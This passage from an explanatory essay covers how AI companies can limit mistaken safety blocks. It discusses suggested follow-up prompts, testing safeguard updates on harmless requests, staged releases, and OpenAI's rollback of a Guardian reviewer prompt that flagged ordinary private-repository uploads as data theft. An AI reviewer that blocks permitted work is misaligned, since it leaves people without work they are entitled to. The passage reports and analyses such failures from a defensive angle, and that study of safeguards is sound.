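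An easier remedy is to help the user recover without an appeal. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcements, records that version 0.166.0 of Codex, released on 29 October, added clearer explanations of safety blocks and a choice of safer follow-up prompts. If a suggested prompt gets a programmer what she needs in one minute instead of ten, it cuts the time lost to a mistaken block by nine-tenths without changing the classifier. The suggested prompts don't help someone who needs the blocked answer itself.

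### Testing, staged release and rollback

Some mistaken blocks come from a bad update, and a company can catch many of these by testing each new version on work it knows to be harmless, as antivirus companies do with lists of known-good files. Antivirus software can recognize exact copies of these files, so the companies can also use the lists to exempt them from deletion.

Requests to an AI model are less suited to exemptions. Two people rarely phrase a question identically, and an attacker could copy an approved phrase and add something dangerous to it. Mail administrators' lists of trusted senders had the same weakness, since attackers could impersonate a sender on the list. An AI company would do better to test each update to its safeguards on a list of harmless requests, and hold back any update that starts flagging them.

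The antivirus record suggests that such a test is useful but not sufficient, and the list it uses has to resemble what customers do. Sophos tested its updates on tens of millions of files and still flagged its own updater, while McAfee missed a conflict with a very common version of Windows because its test environment had been altered.

A staged release can catch what the list misses. Suppose a model handles a million harmless requests a day and an update triples its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the company first gives the update to 1% of users, flags on their requests will rise from about ten a day to about 30, which should be enough for engineers to notice. About 20 extra requests are blocked that day, compared with 2,000 if everyone gets the update at once.

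The drawback is that everyone else can still use an attack that the update would stop in the meantime. A day's delay would do very little harm for a bypass as minor as the one Amazon reported. If attackers were already using a bypass against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity, which is surely right.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in stages, beginning with a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It expects to broaden access as it gets better at verifying users and monitoring misuse. This lets OpenAI learn from a group with few attackers, although everyone else has to wait.

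If a faulty update gets through anyway, the company needs to be able to withdraw it. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an update to Guardian, the automatic reviewer that judges whether actions proposed by its coding agent, Codex, are safe. Version 0.144.0, released on 9 July, had given the reviewer a new prompt. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post, reports that the reviewer then mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for attempts to steal data. Programmers often make such uploads several times a day, so testing even a short list of common actions should have exposed the fault.

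On 13 July OpenAI released version 0.144.2, which restored the reviewer's previous policy and behaviour. The release note, as quoted in the post, describes the problem as "a prompting regression". The note confirms the rollback, but the account of what the reviewer blocked comes from the post. The post doesn't say how many people were affected.

Four days is a long time for a team that can't upload its work, but the repair was much simpler than McAfee's. OpenAI still had a version that worked, and the reviewer had blocked actions without deleting anything, so programmers could update Codex and repeat the upload. Anyone who didn't install the new version probably still had the fault.

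Anthropic could not have reversed its June classifier so easily. The older version blocked routine coding less often, but restoring it would have reopened the bypass that prompted the government's export controls on the model.
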